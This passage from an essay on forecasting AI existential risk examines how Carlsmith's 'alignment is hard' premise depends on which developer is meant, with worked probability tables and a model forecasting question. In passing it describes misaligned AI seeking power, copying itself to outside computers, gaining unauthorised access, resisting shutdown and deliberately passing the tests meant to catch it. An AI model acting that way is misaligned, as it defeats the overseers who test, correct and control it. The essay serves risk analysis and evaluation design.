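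But Soares also expects the leading team to make bad decisions. He imagines developers who see their AI planning to kill everyone and retrain it until it no longer seems to be doing so, and a team that deploys an unsafe system because a government already has a copy and is using it even more dangerously. His 95% estimate therefore combines technical difficulty, a short deadline and carelessness. In his reply, Carlsmith questions the deadline because he expects researchers to have years to learn from systems advanced enough to show them the real problem. They could agree about the alignment requirement and still give very different estimates because they expect the leading team to have different amounts of time.

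A later essay that summarises Carlsmith's report gives the difficulty premise a 55% probability. Its author hopes that "we" will eventually solve some of the difficulties, where "we" could mean one laboratory or the whole field. Unusually, Greenblatt specifies the level of effort, but the estimates are for an AI takeover rather than the difficulty premise.

The forecasting company Good Judgment also surveyed superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, about the argument. Its survey was very similar to the reviewers' and again named no developer. The superforecasters made their estimates alone, then discussed them and updated them in May 2023. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that they gave the difficulty premise 58%, compared with his 40%. But they gave 25% to the next premise, that misaligned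 systems will cause over $1 trillion of damage, compared with his 65%.

The superforecasters may have had a less careful developer in mind than Carlsmith did. The difficulty premise is easier to satisfy for such a developer, but that developer's failure is weaker evidence that the world is in serious trouble. Alternatively, they may have agreed with Carlsmith about the developer but had more confidence in regulators and engineers. Their numbers fit both explanations, which would have been easier to tell apart if the question had named the developer.

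Surveys that ask when alignment will be solved also leave out which developer they mean. In a 2022 survey of the AI risk community, the median date for solving alignment was 2060, three to six years after the median date for an AI catastrophe. A single date implies that alignment happens once, for everyone. If the most careful developer aligned its systems in 2050 and the least careful one never adopted the method, respondents could disagree about whether 2050 was the right answer.

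### Counting carelessness twice

Leaving the developer unnamed causes another problem when a forecaster multiplies the premises together. Carlsmith gives 65% to the premise about $1 trillion of damage partly because developers vary widely in caution. He expects the less responsible ones to use APS systems even if those systems might seek power, and expects this to put pressure on the others. The 65% is therefore already higher because some developers are careless.

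Suppose a forecaster judges the difficulty premise for the least careful developer, gives it 95%, and multiplies this by Carlsmith's 65%, the chance of serious damage given that the premise is true. Carelessness has then raised both numbers. That can be legitimate, but both numbers must use the same version of the premise. A premise about the least careful developer is true in many cases where more careful companies have aligned systems. Those systems could help prevent the damage, so the forecaster should use a lower second number than someone who assumes that every developer has failed.

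This is easy to overlook when people quote the premises separately. Thorstad, for example, restates them as unconditional claims. That works for his purpose of criticising the reasons for believing them, but people need to know what each premise assumes to multiply the probabilities correctly.

Judging the premise for the most careful developer leads to the opposite error. In the opening example of two companies, the premise is false for the careful one, so the chain of premises adds nothing to the estimated risk, even though its rival has deployed a misaligned system that could do enormous damage.

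In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says his premises might miss some cases, including those where "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway", although he doubts that such cases make up most of the risk. He also describes his overall estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports the same difficulty at a workshop on a computer model of Carlsmith's argument. Participants took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. A single careless developer can make the first condition true. The participants noticed that both conditions could be true while conscientious projects had aligned systems and reckless competitors did not, which made the later premises hard to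 assess.

Several of them suggested splitting the premise into two parts, one on how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and the other on how difficult it is to create aligned ones. A forecaster could then believe both that alignment is fairly easy and that someone will still fail at it.

### Adding up the two routes to damage

A forecaster can avoid both errors by estimating the risk separately for different levels of difficulty and adding the results. In the worked example, the most careful developer has 12 months to solve alignment, so the problem is too hard for everyone if it takes longer than that. If it takes between half a month and 12 months, it is too hard only for less careful developers. The table gives an illustrative chance that each case leads to power-seeking that causes over $1 trillion of damage.

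| How hard alignment is | Chance of this case | Chance of serious damage in this case | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard for everyone | 32% | 80% | 26% |
| Too hard only for less careful developers | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Easy enough for everyone | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The total risk of serious damage is 57%. Damage is less likely when some developers succeed, because customers can choose an aligned system, defenders can use one, and governments can require careless companies to copy a method that works. These responses are possible only if someone has an aligned system.

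A forecaster who judges the premise only for the most careful developer gets 26%, less than half of the total. One who judges it for the least careful developer must multiply the 95% by about 60%, the average chance of damage across the two cases where someone fails, to get the right total. If they instead use the 80% that applies when everyone fails, they get 76%, which is much too high.

The distinction also matters for the premise that power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost power. With Carlsmith's numbers for the other premises, the case where alignment is too hard for everyone gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which matches his own total only by coincidence. Adding the case where only less careful developers fail raises the total to 11%. If, in that second case, aligned systems halved the chance that serious damage leads to a permanent loss of power, from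 40% to 20%, the total would be 8%.

Adding up the risk from separate routes also partly answers Soares's more general criticism that long chains of premises push estimates down. Someone who is unsure about six premises and gives each 50% ends up with less than 2%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith replies that some events do require several unlikely things, so a long chain can be appropriate. But a catastrophe doesn't require alignment to be too hard for the most careful developer, so it is a mistake to multiply the whole risk by the chance of that.

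### When an average is enough

Another option is to average over the developers that might deploy first. Suppose the most careful developer has a 50% chance of being first, the typical one 40% and the least careful one 10%. The chance that the first developer fails is then

0.5 × 32% + 0.4 × 68% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 53%.

This average is the right number if the first deployment settles the outcome. That could happen if a misaligned system would take over before anyone else deployed, and an aligned one would protect the world from every later system. The average would also suit a government that planned to buy one advanced system and had these chances of choosing each developer.

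The average is misleading if later deployments matter too. If all three developers deploy within a year and nobody can contain a misaligned system, the chance that at least one fails is 95%, not 53%. The least careful developer barely affects the average because it is rarely the first to deploy. If its budget rose from half a month to three months, the average would fall only from 53% to 50%, but the chance that at least one developer fails would fall from 95% to 68%. An official who saw only the average might conclude that regulating the least careful developer would do little to reduce the risk.

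Even a correctly calculated average can hide a lot. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a forecast could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but he prefers to show how likely different levels of risk are. A forecaster who averages over developers could similarly publish each developer's chance of failure and its chance of being first. Readers who expect a different company to lead could then recalculate the average.

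### A model question

A usable question has to fix the developer, the system's capability, the date, the safety budget and the test of success. For example:

> Suppose that before 1 January 2030, [developer] builds an AI system that can complete, without human help, at least half of a fixed set of research projects that would each take an expert a month. Suppose the developer then does as much alignment work as a good laboratory's safety team could do in [number] months, and deploys the system. What is the probability that, during its first two years in use, the system will seek power in ways the developer did not intend?

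The organiser of the forecast would publish the set of projects in advance, or at least give it to a trusted third party, so that nobody could change the standard later. They would also need to define how serious an incident must be and list what counts as power-seeking, which might include an AI copying itself to outside computers, gaining unauthorised access, and resisting shutdown. Garfinkel wrote that when he gave his 15%, he wasn't sure whether mild cases counted and had to assume they didn't.

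The question specifies the budget because forecasters who agree on how much work alignment takes could otherwise give different answers. One might expect Anthropic to spend a year on alignment, for example, while another expects three months. A forecaster who also wants to predict the budget can do so in a separate question.

In the worked example, the developers differ only in their budgets, so changing the developer means changing the number of months. If every misaligned system reveals itself within the two years, the answers are:

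| Developer in the question | Alignment work | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most careful | 12 months | 32% |
| Typical | 3 months | 68% |
| Least careful | half a month | 95% |
| First to deploy, with the chances above | depends on who is first | 53% |
| At least one of the three | each developer's own budget | 95% |

All five answers come from the same beliefs about how hard alignment is.

### Objections to the question

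The most serious difficulty is that nobody could verify at the end of the two years that a system was aligned. As Carlsmith warns, a misaligned system may deliberately pass the tests meant to catch it. The organiser could appoint an independent panel with full access to the system and its records, but it would be much easier to prove that a system had sought power than to prove that it hadn't.

Forecasters would then be predicting what the panel finds, which may be very different from what the system did. If the panel caught only half of the misaligned systems, the answers for the most careful, typical and least careful developers would fall to 16%, 34% and 48%. The gap between developers could almost disappear if careless developers kept worse records. If the panel caught half of the most careful developer's misaligned systems but only a fifth of the least careful developer's, the answers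 would be 16% and 19%. The organiser should therefore also ask forecasters how likely the panel is to miss a misaligned system, separately for each developer.

In the worst outcome, where the system permanently disempowers humanity, no panel would be left to settle the question and no prediction market would pay out. Bettors would have no financial reason to consider that outcome, so the market price would reflect only the failures that humanity survives. A survey that asks forecasters what they believe avoids this problem, but it can't reward them for being right.

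A careful developer might also decide not to deploy. Suppose the most careful developer recognises half of its misaligned systems in time and cancels them. Its chance of building a misaligned system is still 32%, but only 19% of the systems it deploys are misaligned. In the model question, the system is deployed whatever the developer finds, so the answer stays at 32%. A forecaster who counted only released systems would make alignment look easier than it was, particularly for careful developers. The drawback of assuming deployment is that nobody will see how a cancelled system would have behaved in use, so the panel would have to rely on tests.

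The safety budget is also hard to measure. Companies don't publish it, and much alignment work also makes a product more useful. The panel could make a rough estimate from staff records and computing logs if the company agreed to share them. A simpler question could use something outsiders can see, such as the time between the end of training and release, but a company can hold a finished model for months without doing any alignment work on it.

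Finally, Carlsmith warns that overly precise premises can artificially narrow the range of scenarios they cover. This question excludes a system that narrowly misses the capability threshold or waits three years before seeking power. It also excludes a group that downloads and modifies a published model, since that group didn't build the system. The organiser could cover modified copies with a second question about anyone who runs the system.
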